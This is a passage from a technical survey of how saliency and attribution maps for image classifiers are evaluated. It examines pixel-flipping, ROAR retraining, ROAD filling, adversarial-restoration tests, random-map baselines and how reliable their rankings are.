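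For example, Wu and colleagues compared a random map with maps from Transformer Attribution and from the network's raw attention weights on one photograph of a linnet. By the time 30% of the pixels were masked, the probability of the class had fallen by more than 0.9 under all three. Little probability was left to lose, so the remaining steps couldn't distinguish the maps, and all three received high AOPCs. When the steps are coarse and the curve collapses this early, most of the score depends on a part of the curve where every method looks the same.

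On all three datasets, Integrated Gradients scored best when the most relevant pixels were masked first and worst when the least relevant were masked first. If the map had ranked the pixels correctly, the output would have fallen quickly in the first order and slowly in the second, but it apparently fell quickly in both. Pixel isolation would explain this, since the top and bottom pixels in an Integrated Gradients map are both scattered, while the attention-based maps give values to whole patches. Wu and colleagues do not test this explanation. They treat the reversal as a sign that the scores depend too heavily on the masking order, and propose masking each tenth of the pixels separately.

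Cohen, Chefer and Wolf (2025), in *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods*, ran similar comparisons on three convolutional networks and the transformer ViT-B/16. They masked between 10% and 50% of the pixels and checked whether the classifier's prediction changed. With pixel deletion, random maps were hard to tell apart from real ones on all four networks. When the mean colour replaced the masked pixels, this happened only on the three convolutional networks.

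They summarised this as a distance from random. For each way of masking, they rescaled the methods' areas under the curve to run from 0 to 1, averaged them over the real methods and took the difference between that average and the random map's area. A larger distance means a clearer separation between the real methods and the random map.

| Way of changing the pixels | ResNet-50 | VGG | AlexNet | ViT-B/16 |
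|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | 0.26 | 0.18 | 0.32 | 0.19 |
| Mean colour | 0.22 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.54 |
| Cohen and colleagues' inpainting | 0.49 | 0.55 | 0.69 | 0.57 |

On the convolutional networks, blurring separated the maps from random better than the mean colour did, but the distance on AlexNet was still only 0.20. Cohen and colleagues infer that the transformer is more robust to unfamiliar images, which fits the results with blurring and the mean colour but not the 0.19 for deletion. That low figure agrees with the unreliable deletion rankings that *Back to the Baseline* found on a transformer, and with the near-random scores that Poolpol and colleagues got from "black" replacement. Because the formula for the distances takes an absolute value, a distance of 0.26 could mean that the real methods did better than the random map by that much on average, or that they did worse.

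SmoothGrad ranked first on the convolutional networks under all three usual ways of masking. Cohen and colleagues suspect this is because its maps are scattered across the image, so masking according to them disturbs the network more. This matches Wang and Wang's pattern with a different set of methods, although the evidence consists of examples rather than an experiment that varies how scattered the maps are.

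The last row of the table comes from a test that uses Stable Diffusion, an image generator, to redraw the top-ranked parts of the image, aiming for the classifier's second choice. A map earns credit only if the prediction switches to that class, so a random change to "jigsaw puzzle" no longer counts. But the test also averages every map, including the random one, over patches of 16 by 16 pixels before redrawing. This removes most of the difference between dots and patches, so the better separation may come partly from the patches and not only from the realistic content. When Cohen and colleagues redrew individual pixels instead, the test got worse, particularly on convolutional networks. They attribute this to the generator, which handles isolated pixels badly.

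### A poor map or a misled test

A simple calculation shows why the curve can't settle what went wrong. Suppose the fall in the class score after a given number of steps has two parts: the evidence that masking removed, $E$, and the disturbance it caused, $D$. In a real network the two may interact, but treating them as a sum is enough to show the difficulty. The difference between a map and a random ordering is then

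$$(E_{\text{map}}-E_{\text{random}})+(D_{\text{map}}-D_{\text{random}})$$

The test measures only the total drop in score, not how much comes from removing evidence and how much from disturbance. If the score falls by 4 with the map and by 5 with the random ordering, the map may have removed evidence worth 3 and caused a disturbance of 1, while the random ordering removed evidence worth 1 and caused a disturbance of 4. In that case the map is good and the test result is misleading. But the same two curves could also arise if the map removed evidence worth 1 and caused a disturbance of 3, while the random ordering removed evidence worth 1.5 and caused a disturbance of 3.5, in which case the map really is worse than chance.

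A researcher needs evidence beyond the curves to tell whether the map or the test is at fault. For Grad-CAM on VGG-16, the hybrid experiment points mainly to the test, because the region that Grad-CAM marked did matter. For the input gradient on SUN397, the equal regions make disturbance a less likely cause, so the map is more likely at fault. Srinivas and Fleuret's first experiment leaves the question open because they did not compare masks of similar texture.

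An early collapse of the random curve is also ambiguous, because random masking can remove evidence suddenly even without disturbance. In the three-input model with the minimum, masking one input at random lowered the score from 1.4 to 0.6 on average. Removing a third of the inputs thus cut the score by 57%, although each removal was clean. A network that needs many parts of an object at once could lose its evidence just as suddenly. The hybrid experiment does not exclude this, since dots scattered through Grad-CAM's region could damage many parts of the object at the same time.

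A better control would keep the map's texture but remove its information about the image. For Grad-CAM, one candidate is the Grad-CAM map of an unrelated photograph, which masks patches of similar size and smoothness but places them without regard to the image being tested. It would still have some advantage over a truly uninformed choice because photographers tend to centre their subjects, but unlike a random ordering, it would mask patches instead of scattered pixels. The input gradient's pixels are already scattered, so a random ordering is a fairer comparison for it, and losing to one is stronger evidence against a gradient map than against Grad-CAM.

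ROAR trains a new classifier on the masked images, so that they resemble its training data. Even then, several gradient-based maps do no better than a random ranking, so the unfamiliarity of masked images can't fully explain their poor results.

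## Retraining the classifier on masked images

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, introduced ROAR, short for Remove And Retrain. The test works as follows:

1. Train a ResNet-50 on the original images.
2. Compute a saliency map for every training image and every test image.
3. In each image, replace the top-ranked share of the pixels with the mean colour.
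4. Train a new ResNet-50 from scratch on the masked training images.
5. Measure its accuracy on the masked test images.

Lower accuracy after retraining counts in an attribution method's favor, because it means the masked pixels held information the new network could not find elsewhere. Hooker and colleagues masked 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% of the pixels. They trained five networks at each level to average out chance differences between training runs, or 25 networks per attribution method per dataset. The datasets were ImageNet, Food 101 (photographs of dishes) and Birdsnap (photographs of bird species). As controls, they used two rankings that do not depend on the classifier, a random one and one from a Sobel filter, which ranks pixels by edge strength.

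Pixel flipping can produce a curve for a single image, but ROAR gives one accuracy for a whole dataset. *Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models* (2022) notes that ROAR therefore tests which variables matter to a model's accuracy rather than to a specific prediction.

### How much accuracy retraining restores

The original network had an accuracy of 76.68% on clean ImageNet photographs. When Hooker and colleagues masked 90% of the pixels at random, its accuracy fell to 0.5%, close to the 0.1% expected from guessing among 1,000 classes. New networks trained on images masked in the same way reached 63.53%. The remaining tenth of the pixels, about 5,000 in a 224 by 224 image, was enough for them to classify most photographs correctly.

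Without retraining, accuracy fell by 76.2 points, to 0.5%. Retraining restored 63.0 of those points, or 83%. This recovery can't all be attributed to the masked images becoming familiar, because a new network can also learn to use evidence that the original one ignored. Where the dots broke up a leopard's fur, for instance, a new network could switch to colour and outline. Still, the experiment shows that the fall to 0.5% does not measure how much class information the masking removed.

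### Gradient maps against random pixels

The main comparison included the input gradient, Integrated Gradients and guided backpropagation. It also included two methods that, like SmoothGrad, compute maps for several noisy copies of an image. SmoothGrad-Squared squares the maps before averaging them, and VarGrad takes the variance of the maps. The table gives the retrained networks' accuracy, in per cent, with 90% of the pixels masked.

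| Ranking | ImageNet | Food 101 | Birdsnap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No masking | 76.68 | 84.54 | 66.65 |
| Random | 63.53 | 68.37 | 38.12 |
| Sobel filter | 65.94 | 69.58 | 44.33 |
| Input gradient | 66.75 | 78.36 | 56.08 |
| Integrated Gradients | 68.20 | 80.87 | 60.30 |
| Guided backpropagation | 70.38 | 75.69 | 59.76 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared, from the gradient | 11.09 | 8.34 | 12.40 |
| VarGrad, from the gradient | 10.41 | 15.69 | 9.23 |

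The retrained classifier was more accurate after masking by any of the three basic methods than after random masking. Hooker and colleagues write that this held at every level of masking, but in their own figures, masking 10% of pixels by guided backpropagation gave slightly lower accuracy than random masking on all three datasets (72.29% against 72.65% on ImageNet, for instance).

Ordinary SmoothGrad did not help. On Birdsnap, a classifier retrained on only the 10% of pixels that a SmoothGrad map of the gradient ranked lowest still reached 65.02% accuracy, barely below the 66.65% for intact photographs.

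SmoothGrad-Squared differs from SmoothGrad only in squaring the maps before averaging them, yet it beat the random ranking by a wide margin. Hooker and colleagues also squared the three basic maps without averaging, which ranks pixels by absolute value. This moved all three from below random to slightly above it. The sign of the map values evidently explains part of the basic maps' poor results, but not the much larger gain from averaging squared maps.

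### The sixteen-feature example

To check that ROAR itself works, Hooker and colleagues generated artificial data with 16 features, only four of which carry information about the label:

$$\mathbf{x}=\frac{\mathbf{a}z}{10}+\mathbf{d}\eta+\frac{\boldsymbol{\epsilon}}{10},\qquad y=(z>0)$$

The label $y$ indicates whether the random number $z$ is positive. Only the first four entries of $\mathbf{a}$ are nonzero, so only the first four features contain $z$. All 16 features also contain the much stronger noise $\eta$, in fixed proportions given by $\mathbf{d}$, and $\boldsymbol{\epsilon}$ adds a little separate noise to each.

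Hooker and colleagues fitted a linear model by least squares, then masked features in what they considered the worst possible order, starting with the 12 uninformative ones. Accuracy fell quickly without retraining, but with retraining it held steady until all 12 were masked and masking of the informative features began. They concluded that the test without retraining had rewarded a completely wrong ranking, and that the ranking's failure was visible under ROAR, the test with retraining.

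Their conclusion assumes that a model has no use for a feature that carries no information about the label. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) gives a smaller counterexample. Let $x_1=s+d$ and $x_2=d$, where $s$ is the signal and $d$ is noise. The second feature contains no signal, but $x_1-x_2$ recovers $s$ exactly, so the best linear model gives the features weights of 1 and −1. Statisticians call $x_2$ a suppressor variable.

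The 12 uninformative features are suppressors too. For the formula above, the least-squares weights are proportional to

$$\mathbf{a}-\frac{\mathbf{a}\cdot\mathbf{d}}{|\mathbf{d}|^2+0.01}\,\mathbf{d}$$

An uninformative feature has a zero in $\mathbf{a}$, but the term containing $\mathbf{d}$ still gives it a nonzero weight unless $\mathbf{a}\cdot\mathbf{d}$ is exactly zero, which practically never happens with randomly drawn vectors.

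For example, suppose the first four entries of $\mathbf{a}$ are 1, the first four entries of $\mathbf{d}$ are 2, 2, 0 and 0, and the other 12 entries of $\mathbf{d}$ are 1. The informative features then have weights of about 0.6, 0.6, 1 and 1, and each uninformative feature has a weight of −0.2.

| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| All 16 features | 84% |
| 12 uninformative features masked, same model | 54% |
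| 12 uninformative features masked, model retrained | 80% |

The original model needs the 12 features to cancel the noise that enters through features 1 and 2. Without those 12, its accuracy is close to chance. The retrained model compensates by ignoring features 1 and 2 and relying on 3 and 4, which makes it a different model.

In a faithful map of contributions, each feature's score would be its weight multiplied by its value. The typical size of that product is 1.2 for features 1 and 2, 0.20 for each uninformative feature and 0.14 for features 3 and 4. The map would correctly rank all 12 uninformative features above two of the informative ones for the original model. The order that Hooker and colleagues tested is not faithful, since features 1 and 2 should come first, but the fast fall without retraining reflects the model's real dependence on the masked features.

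ROAR detects some suppressors. In the two-feature example, masking $x_2$ leaves only $s+d$, and retraining cannot separate $s$ from $d$. ROAR misses the 12 features here because the retrained classifier can cancel the noise using only the four informative ones.

### What the data offer and what the classifier uses

*Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (Wilming, Budding and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes the features that influence a model from those that have a statistical relation to the label. It gives the example of a measurement, such as a blood marker, that reveals a disease but has a different normal level in men and women, though the disease is equally common in both. An accurate model would use the patient's sex to correct the measurement, and a doctor who saw "sex" on a list of important features might wrongly conclude that it affects the risk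 of disease.

For this reason, Wilming and colleagues count a feature as important only if it is related to the label. They trained linear classifiers on artificial images of 8 by 8 pixels in which the right half contained nothing related to the class. The gradient, LRP and several other methods still gave high values to the upper right corner, which contained only structured noise. Wilming and colleagues count this as an error. But the high values may correctly describe what the classifier does, because it can use that corner to cancel the same noise elsewhere in the image.

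*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) contrasts two legitimate aims. An applicant wants to know why a model made a prediction about them, while a scientist uses a model to discover which variables matter in nature. ROAR suits the scientist better. *GANMEX* (2020) similarly observes that ROAR measures a series of retrained models, so it mainly indicates whether a method finds the key features of the dataset.

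*On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2026) proves that a map can do better on ROAR while containing no information about the model. In its example, an image has two pixels, each 0 or 1 at random, and the label equals the first pixel. Suppose that a model relies on the second pixel and an accurate map marks it. ROAR masks that pixel, and the new classifier can still get the label from the first. If a rule instead marks the first pixel for every model, ROAR masks the first pixel and the new classifier can only guess, so the rule gets a better score than the accurate map.

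Hooker and colleagues acknowledged that ROAR evaluates a different model from the one the maps explain, but argued that if accuracy drops, the masked pixels were very likely informative to the original model as well. The two-pixel example shows that this is not always true. Their argument is more plausible for a well-trained network, which will have learned to use much of the strong evidence in its training images. But two networks with the same accuracy can rely on different evidence, and ROAR cannot give a map a higher score for showing that difference correctly.

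### Redundant pixels and negative values

If several pixels carry the same information, masking some of them may not lower a retrained network's accuracy. Hooker and colleagues therefore masked images at several levels and looked for the sudden drop in accuracy that would occur once the last copy of the information was masked. This can reveal redundancy, but a map still scores no better for correctly ranking the copy that the original classifier used. The 63.53% accuracy after random masking suggests that photographs contain much redundant information.

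*Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP* (2021) addresses this problem for text by recomputing the importance values after each round of retraining. Hooker and colleagues considered this step necessary for models that ignore some of their inputs, such as very simple decision trees, but unnecessary for deep networks. Recomputing helps to find the remaining copies, but it requires explaining a new model in every round.

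Negative map values cause a more specific problem. In *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme*, Cai, Ardoin and colleagues (2025) point out that masking from the highest value down leaves the most negative pixels until last. These pixels may count against the class and still be very informative to a new classifier. Suppose stripes count for "zebra" and against "tiger". ROAR masks the stripes in photographs of zebras and leaves them in photographs of tigers, so stripes identify a tiger with certainty in the masked dataset. Cai and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, masking increases the information in such shared features.

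They reproduced the worse-than-random result for the input gradient, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients on three small image datasets. They also tried ranking pixels by absolute value. In the example they show, masking 90% of the pixels according to the Integrated Gradients ranking gave an accuracy 6% below that of random masking.

The Birdsnap results of Hooker and colleagues fit this explanation. In a variant of ROAR that keeps the top-ranked pixels and masks the rest, the top tenth of the Integrated Gradients ranking gave 62.64% accuracy, the bottom tenth gave 60.30%, and a random tenth gave only about 38%. Both ends of the ranking were far more informative than a random sample, as one would expect if strongly positive and strongly negative pixels both lie on the bird. Integrated Gradients apparently gave large values to relevant pixels, but the signed ranking put the negative ones at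 the bottom.

### Masks that reveal the class

The new classifier can use the positions of the masked pixels as well as the content of the visible ones. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a classifier that decides whether an object is on the left or the right of an image. A good map marks the object, and ROAR masks it. The new classifier can then get the answer from the position of the mask. Its accuracy stays high, so the map scores poorly on ROAR.

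They describe the leak with mutual information, written $I$, which measures how much knowing one thing reveals about another. For the class $C$, the mask $M$ and the masked image $x'$,

$$I(x';C)=I(C;x'\mid M)+I(C;M)-I(C;M\mid x')$$

The left side is all the class information that the new classifier can get from the masked image. A fair test would measure only $I(C;x'\mid M)$, the information in the pixel values once the mask is known. The term $I(C;M)$ is the information in the mask's shape, and the subtracted term $I(C;M\mid x')$ is what the mask would add once the masked image is known. If every masked pixel has the same conspicuous colour, the mask can be recovered from the image, so the subtracted term is zero and the new classifier can use all the class information in the mask's shape.

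To measure the leak, Rong and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on only the masks from ten-class CIFAR-10 images. With masks from a SmoothGrad version of Integrated Gradients, accuracy reached almost 80%, compared with 85% for a network trained on the full images. They also trained a small network to find masked pixels that had been filled with the mean colour, and it made almost no mistakes. The new classifier in ROAR could therefore recover the mask and use it, but these experiments do not measure how much it does so when real pixels are also available.

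The mask may even reveal the original classifier's prediction. In Song and colleagues' procedure for ROAR, each map explains the class that the original classifier predicts, including for test images. If maps for different classes have recognisably different shapes, the new classifier can learn to infer the prediction from the mask. A random mask cannot leak this information, which gives the random ranking an advantage in the comparison.

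The leak also affects how the methods rank. Rong and colleagues compared eight attribution methods on CIFAR-10, retraining after masking the most relevant pixels first and again after masking the least relevant first. When they replaced masked pixels with the mean colour, the two rankings had a correlation of −0.01, so they were effectively unrelated. The SmoothGrad version of Integrated Gradients ranked last among four related methods in the first order and top in the second. When they instead filled the gaps with noisy averages of the neighbouring pixels, which are harder to spot, the correlation rose to 0.61. They suggest that the leak caused much of the disagreement, although the new filling also changed how much of the masked content a network could recover.

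### A preference for patches

Retraining also changes which mask textures do well. Song and colleagues masked photographs of birds from the CUB-200 collection in two ways that both ignore the classifier, using either scattered random pixels or one randomly placed rectangle of the same total area. These are the accuracies after retraining:

| Share of the image masked | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% |
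|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scattered pixels | 75.6% | 72.7% | 71.0% | 67.7% | 62.0% |
| One rectangle | 65.9% | 43.8% | 28.2% | 17.1% | 5.3% |

Without retraining, masking scattered pixels reduced the classifier's performance more than masking the connected patches of a Grad-CAM map, so the test was biased towards scattered masks. A retrained network can learn to compensate for isolated masked pixels, but it can't reconstruct a bird's head from the surrounding leaves. ROAR, which retrains the classifier, is therefore biased towards connected masks instead.

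Song and colleagues then tested whether this bias affects real saliency maps. They smoothed each map with either a blur or a filter that replaces every value with the largest one nearby. Neither operation uses the image or the classifier, so it can't add information about the classifier to the map. Across three datasets, nine maps and three levels of masking, the blur improved the ROAR result in 76 of 81 comparisons, and the other filter improved it in 74. Grad-CAM gave inconclusive results, probably because its maps are already smooth.

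These counts show that the score can rise without any new information about the classifier, but they don't prove that the smoothed maps are worse. Averaging a noisy measurement with its neighbours adds no new information either, but it can give a better estimate. If the speckle in a gradient map is noise, a blurred version may locate the evidence more accurately. The comparison between scattered pixels and a rectangle doesn't have this ambiguity, because neither contains any information about the classifier.

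Song and colleagues also measured each map's total variation, which is low when neighbouring pixels have similar values. Among the unsmoothed maps, a linear fit to total variation explained 82% to 95% of the variance in ROAR accuracy. They recommend reporting total variation next to the ROAR score. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2021) had reported the same effect in *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information*. Their method scored slightly below Grad-CAM on CIFAR-10, and smoothing its maps eliminated the difference.

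The bias toward patches probably contributed to the success of SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad. Hooker and colleagues noticed that these methods seemed to remove whole objects, while the others removed pixels spread over the image. But the bias is unlikely to be the whole explanation. On Birdsnap, masking 10% of the pixels according to SmoothGrad-Squared maps of guided backpropagation reduced accuracy to 38.8%, 21 points lower than random masking did. On CUB-200, masking a random rectangle of that size lowered accuracy by only 10 points more than masking scattered pixels did. The comparison is rough because the datasets and training differ, but it suggests that these maps highlighted the birds.

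## Revised tests and whether they agree

ROAR trains a new classifier on masked images so that the test images resemble its training data, but this means it no longer tests the classifier that the map explains. Other revised tests use the same classifier for the map and the test. They change the masking order, the replacement values, the shape of the masked regions, the classifier's original training, or how the test damages the image.

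### Subtracting one masking order from the other

The area between the curves for masking the most relevant pixels first and masking them last can cancel the disturbance that masking causes. Suppose that masking them first lowers the score by 6 on average, 3 from lost evidence and 3 from disturbance, and that masking them last lowers it by 4, 1 from lost evidence and 3 from disturbance. The difference of 2 then comes only from lost evidence.

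A random ordering scores zero on average because its reverse is also random, so it can no longer beat a real map by disturbing the network more. It won't always come last, since a map that ranks pixels backwards scores below zero. This average of zero follows from arithmetic and would hold for any network and any replacement value, so it isn't evidence that the rest of the test works.

Subtracting the curves cancels the disturbance only if the top and the bottom of the ranking form similar patterns. They roughly do in a gradient map, which is speckled throughout, and in Grad-CAM, which is smooth throughout, but not in a map that marks edges. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics* (Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues, 2020) compared four attribution methods and a Sobel edge filter on the small images of CIFAR-10. When the least relevant pixels were masked first, the best scores went to deep Taylor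 decomposition, a relative of LRP, and to the edge filter, which never uses the classifier. Both rank flat areas of colour low, and painting a flat area with the mean colour removes little that a network uses. Subtracting the curves would give an edge map credit for this.

### Filling gaps from the neighbouring pixels

Rong and colleagues, who measured how masks leak the class under retraining, proposed a test called ROAD, for Remove and Debias. It replaces each masked pixel with a weighted average of its eight neighbours and a little noise:

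$$x_{\text{masked}}=\tfrac{1}{6}\,(\text{sum of the 4 side neighbours})+\tfrac{1}{12}\,(\text{sum of the 4 corner neighbours})+\text{noise}$$

If some neighbours are missing too, the procedure solves the equations for all missing pixels together. The filling avoids sharp edges, the most obvious cause of disturbance. ROAD also skips retraining, which Rong and colleagues estimate saves up to 99% of the computation.

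ROAD's filling removes most of what a connected mask covers, but a scattered mask loses content mainly in fine texture. In a sky that brightens steadily from left to right, the weighted average of the eight neighbours equals the missing pixel, so masking one pixel only adds noise. In a checkerboard of black (0) and white (1) pixels, a missing white pixel has four black side neighbours and four white corner neighbours. Each corner has a weight of 1/12, so the filling is 4/12, or 0.33. In the middle of a large hole, the filling is a smooth blend of the colours around the border, and any object there disappears. Like retraining, ROAD should therefore favour connected patches, whereas masking with black dots favours scattered pixels.

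A random ordering should score badly on ROAD, because averaging neighbouring pixels restores most of the scattered pixels that are removed first. But averaging would also restore the pixels removed using a speckled map that located the evidence correctly, so that map could score badly too.

### Masking regions of the same size

Another revised test averages every map over the same regions and masks one region at a time, as Samek and colleagues did with squares. A speckled map can no longer gain from isolated pixels, but the test does not measure how a map ranks the pixels inside a region.

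In *An Experimental Investigation into the Evaluation of Explainability Methods for Computer Vision*, Stassin, Englebert and colleagues give evidence that masking regions instead of individual pixels makes the results steadier. They ranked nine attribution methods and three dummy maps on 2,000 ImageNet photographs with ResNet-50, first masking individual pixels and then patches of 14 by 14 pixels. They repeated both tests with black, white and two kinds of random replacement.

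They compared the rankings using Kendall's tau. Without ties, this is the share of pairs of methods that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Identical rankings have a tau of 1, unrelated rankings about 0 and reversed rankings −1. With patches, the rankings from any two replacement values had a tau above 0.85, so they agreed on more than 92% of pairs. With individual pixels, tau sometimes fell below 0.2, which means the rankings agreed on less than 60% of pairs.

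Even so, both tests gave the random map a good rank on ResNet-50. Regions of equal size can still form different patterns. Patches of 14 by 14 pixels divide a photograph into 256 squares. Masking an 8-by-8 block of these squares away from the border leaves 32 sides where a masked square meets a visible one. Masking 64 squares at random leaves about 181 such sides. The random mask therefore has more than five times as much artificial edge, although both masks cover a quarter of the image.

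The choice of replacement also still affects the results. Poolpol and colleagues reduced every map of a breast scan to equal patches, but "black" replacement still failed to separate the real maps from a random one. When they used attention masking instead, the random map came last in both insertion and deletion.

### Training the classifier on masked images first

In *Feature Perturbation Augmentation for Reliable Evaluation of Importance Estimators in Neural Networks*, Brocki and Chung (2023) put masked images into the classifier's original training data. They altered about half of the training batches, setting a random share of the pixels to zero and adding small squares of zeros. For photographs, they set up to 30% of the pixels to zero and used squares up to 10 pixels wide. A value of zero corresponded to a grey or the mean colour.

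The training happens once and uses no saliency maps. Brocki and Chung then explain and test the same network, which avoids the main objection to ROAR. But someone who wants to explain a classifier already in use can't use this method, because the extra training would produce a different classifier. The extra training also lowered accuracy from 83.5% to 81.5% on Food 101 and from 76.2% to 74.7% on ImageNet.

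Brocki and Chung scored each map by the area between its two curves, using the class score before softmax. The table gives some of their results for ResNet-50 on Food 101.

| Map | Ordinary training | Training with masked images |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Gradient times input, signed | 8.7 | 66.0 |
| Integrated Gradients, signed | 11.6 | 67.7 |
| Gradient, absolute | 15.5 | 24.8 |
| Integrated Gradients, absolute | 22.6 | 29.4 |
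| SmoothGrad times input, signed | 30.3 | 69.4 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared | 31.2 | 31.3 |

The random map comes last in both columns, but the ranking of the real maps changes substantially. Under ordinary training, gradient times input and signed Integrated Gradients score lowest of the nine real maps. In the other column, signed Integrated Gradients rises to second and gradient times input to third, while SmoothGrad-Squared falls from first to fourth. The columns describe two different networks, so each ranking could be right for its own network. If not, at least one is wrong, even though both place the random map last.

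The shape of the curves favours the second column. If a signed map is correct, masking its most negative pixels should remove evidence against the class and raise the class score. In the networks trained on masked images, the score rose while the test masked those pixels, then fell. With ordinary training it fell from the start, apparently because the disturbance from masking outweighed the effect of removing evidence against the class. Training on images with random rectangles cut out did not help either, which suggests that the training masks must resemble the test masks.

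Tomsett and colleagues had found a similar problem. Gradient times input and SHAP, a method based on Shapley values, did well when masking began with the most relevant pixels but worse than random when it began with the most negative ones. They linked this to the network's confidence, since both methods beat random on 1,600 images that the network classified less confidently. A softmax probability already close to 1 has little room to rise. Brocki and Chung recorded the score before softmax, which has no such ceiling, and still saw it rise only after training on masked images, so saturation can't be the only cause.

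However, Brocki and Chung trained their networks to cope with random masks, and the masks made from a saliency map aren't random. They acknowledge that some masks could still act like adversarial examples, and suggest adding such examples to the training. All the methods they compared use the input gradient in some form, so the experiment doesn't show whether the repair would make a comparison between gradient maps and Grad-CAM fair.

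### Replacing masks with adversarial changes

Nieradzik, Stephani and Keuper (2024), in *Reliable Evaluation of Attribution Maps in CNNs*, stopped masking pixels altogether. Their test begins with an adversarial attack called the fast gradient sign method. On a scale from 0 to 255, the attack raises or lowers every colour value by 1, choosing the direction that should make the classifier's error larger:

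$$\delta_i=\varepsilon\,\operatorname{sign}\!\left(\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_i}\right),\qquad \varepsilon=\frac{1}{255}$$

Here $L$ is the loss, a measure of error that training reduces, and colour values range from 0 to 1. The altered image looks the same to a person, but the probability of the correct class is usually much lower. The test then restores the original pixels in the order given by the map and measures the area under the rising probability curve. A larger area counts as better. The test skips images on which the attack fails.

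No black patches or visible edges appear, so the test largely avoids the distribution shift that masking causes. The probability also changed more consistently, staying the same or rising in 97% of steps as more of the original image was restored, whereas under ordinary deletion it moved in the expected direction in only 65% of steps.

Nieradzik and colleagues compared 14 attribution methods with a random map and a Canny edge detector, using five convolutional networks on each of three datasets: ImageNet, pet photographs and chest X-rays. For each of the 15 combinations of network and dataset, they checked whether the random map ranked last and the edge detector second to last. They also used Kendall's tau to compare the rankings from different combinations.

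| Test | Random map last | Edge map second to last | Average tau |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion, black | 2 of 15 | 3 of 15 | 0.236 |
| Insertion, starting from black | 11 of 15 | 4 of 15 | 0.353 |
| Insertion, starting from a blur | 12 of 15 | 12 of 15 | 0.432 |
| Adversarial changes | 15 of 15 | 15 of 15 | 0.466 |

Averaged over all combinations, the random map had a slightly better deletion score (0.302) than Grad-CAM (0.310). Under the adversarial test, the random map scored 0.281 and the weakest real method scored 0.430.

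The average tau overstates how well the rankings of the real methods agree. Sixteen maps form 120 pairs, and 29 of those pairs include the random map or the edge detector. If these two always come last in the same order, the rankings agree on all 29 pairs, and the average tau would be about 0.24 even if the rankings were unrelated on the other 91. Assuming the published 0.466 covers all 16 maps, the average tau among the 14 real methods would be only about 0.30. Two rankings would then agree, on average, on about 65% of the pairs of real methods.

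A more basic difficulty is that the test measures something else. For such small changes, the attack raises the loss by approximately

$$L(x+\delta)-L(x)\approx\varepsilon\sum_i\left|\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_i}\right|$$

Restoring a pixel removes its term from this sum, so ranking pixels by the size of their gradients should give the fastest recovery. The test therefore favours gradient maps by construction. For a linear model, it would reward ranking features by weight, while pixel flipping rewards ranking them by contribution.

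The results fit this analysis. SmoothGrad came first and the input gradient second on all three datasets. Nieradzik and colleagues also used the test to choose how much noise SmoothGrad should add. The smallest of four amounts scored best, and it gives the map closest to a plain gradient. They regard this as a success because that map also looked best, but judging a map by its appearance tests only its plausibility. The adversarial test is better understood as a check on sensitivity maps, which pixel flipping could not evaluate fairly, than as a repaired version of pixel flipping.

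### What the random check can prove

A test that ranks a random map above real ones has a problem that needs explaining, but a test can also rank it last without measuring anything about the classifier. For example, a test that scored maps only by total variation, preferring the smoothest, would rank random noise last every time without using the network.

Using several dummy maps makes the check harder to pass. Stassin and colleagues used a random map, a Sobel filter and a smooth bright spot in the centre of the image. The spot has the texture of a Grad-CAM map but contains no information about the classifier or the image. They tested six measures of faithfulness on ResNet-50 and VGG-16 with ImageNet, and on ResNet-50 with CIFAR-10. None of the six consistently ranked all three dummies low. One, which checks whether the output rises as more important pixels appear, ranked the spot best on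 one dataset and worst on another.

A good score for the central spot is weaker evidence against a test than a good score for random noise, because the subject of a photograph is often in the centre. The spot is still a useful baseline, because if an attribution method scores no better, the test gives no evidence that the method's access to the network helps.

### Agreement across images and datasets

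Tomsett and colleagues borrowed a principle from psychological testing, that a valid measure must also be reliable, meaning it gives consistent results. They trained one convolutional network on CIFAR-10 and, in each of the 10,000 test images, replaced up to 100 of the 1,024 pixels with either the mean colour or random colours. They then ranked the attribution methods separately for each image, treating each image as a rater.

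To measure agreement between the images, they used Krippendorff's alpha:

$$\alpha=1-\frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

$D_o$ is the disagreement observed between rankings and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected by chance. Alpha is 1 when the rankings are identical and about 0 when they are unrelated. The highest alpha was 0.48, for masking the 100 most relevant pixels with the mean colour. Researchers often consider values below 0.65 unreliable. The edge filter, which ranked low on most images, accounted for part of that agreement. Without it, alpha was 0.37, and with random replacement colours it was 0.13.

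With 10,000 images, the average scores still had very narrow confidence intervals. But the low alpha means that the method with the best average may not be the best for a given image.

Some of this disagreement may reflect real differences, since an attribution method can work better on some images than on others. Integrated Gradients with a black reference misses dark objects, so even a perfect test would rank it lower on a photograph of a killer whale than on one of a polar bear, and alpha would count that difference as disagreement.

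Tomsett and colleagues also found signs that the score depends partly on the image, not only on the map. They used Spearman's correlation, which compares ranks instead of raw values and runs from −1 to 1. When the most relevant pixels were flipped first, the AOPCs of different attribution methods, excluding the edge filter, had average correlations of 0.47 to 0.67 across images. If one method scored well on an image, the others tended to score well on it too.

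For SHAP, the AOPCs under the two masking orders had a correlation of 0.77. A high AOPC is good in one order and bad in the other, so the images on which SHAP scored best in one order tended to be the ones on which it scored worst in the other. A likely reason is that the network's output collapses easily on some images, whichever pixels the test masks.

Tomsett and colleagues studied a single small network and presented their results as an illustration. *Evaluating feature attribution methods in the image domain* (Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues, 2024) extended the comparison to eight datasets, from handwritten digits to ImageNet, using 256 correctly classified images from each. It added measures that mask segments of the image, compare a map's values with the effect of masking random sets of pixels, or check how much a map changes when the image changes slightly. Most pairs of measures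 had low correlations, and most measures ranked the methods inconsistently from image to image.

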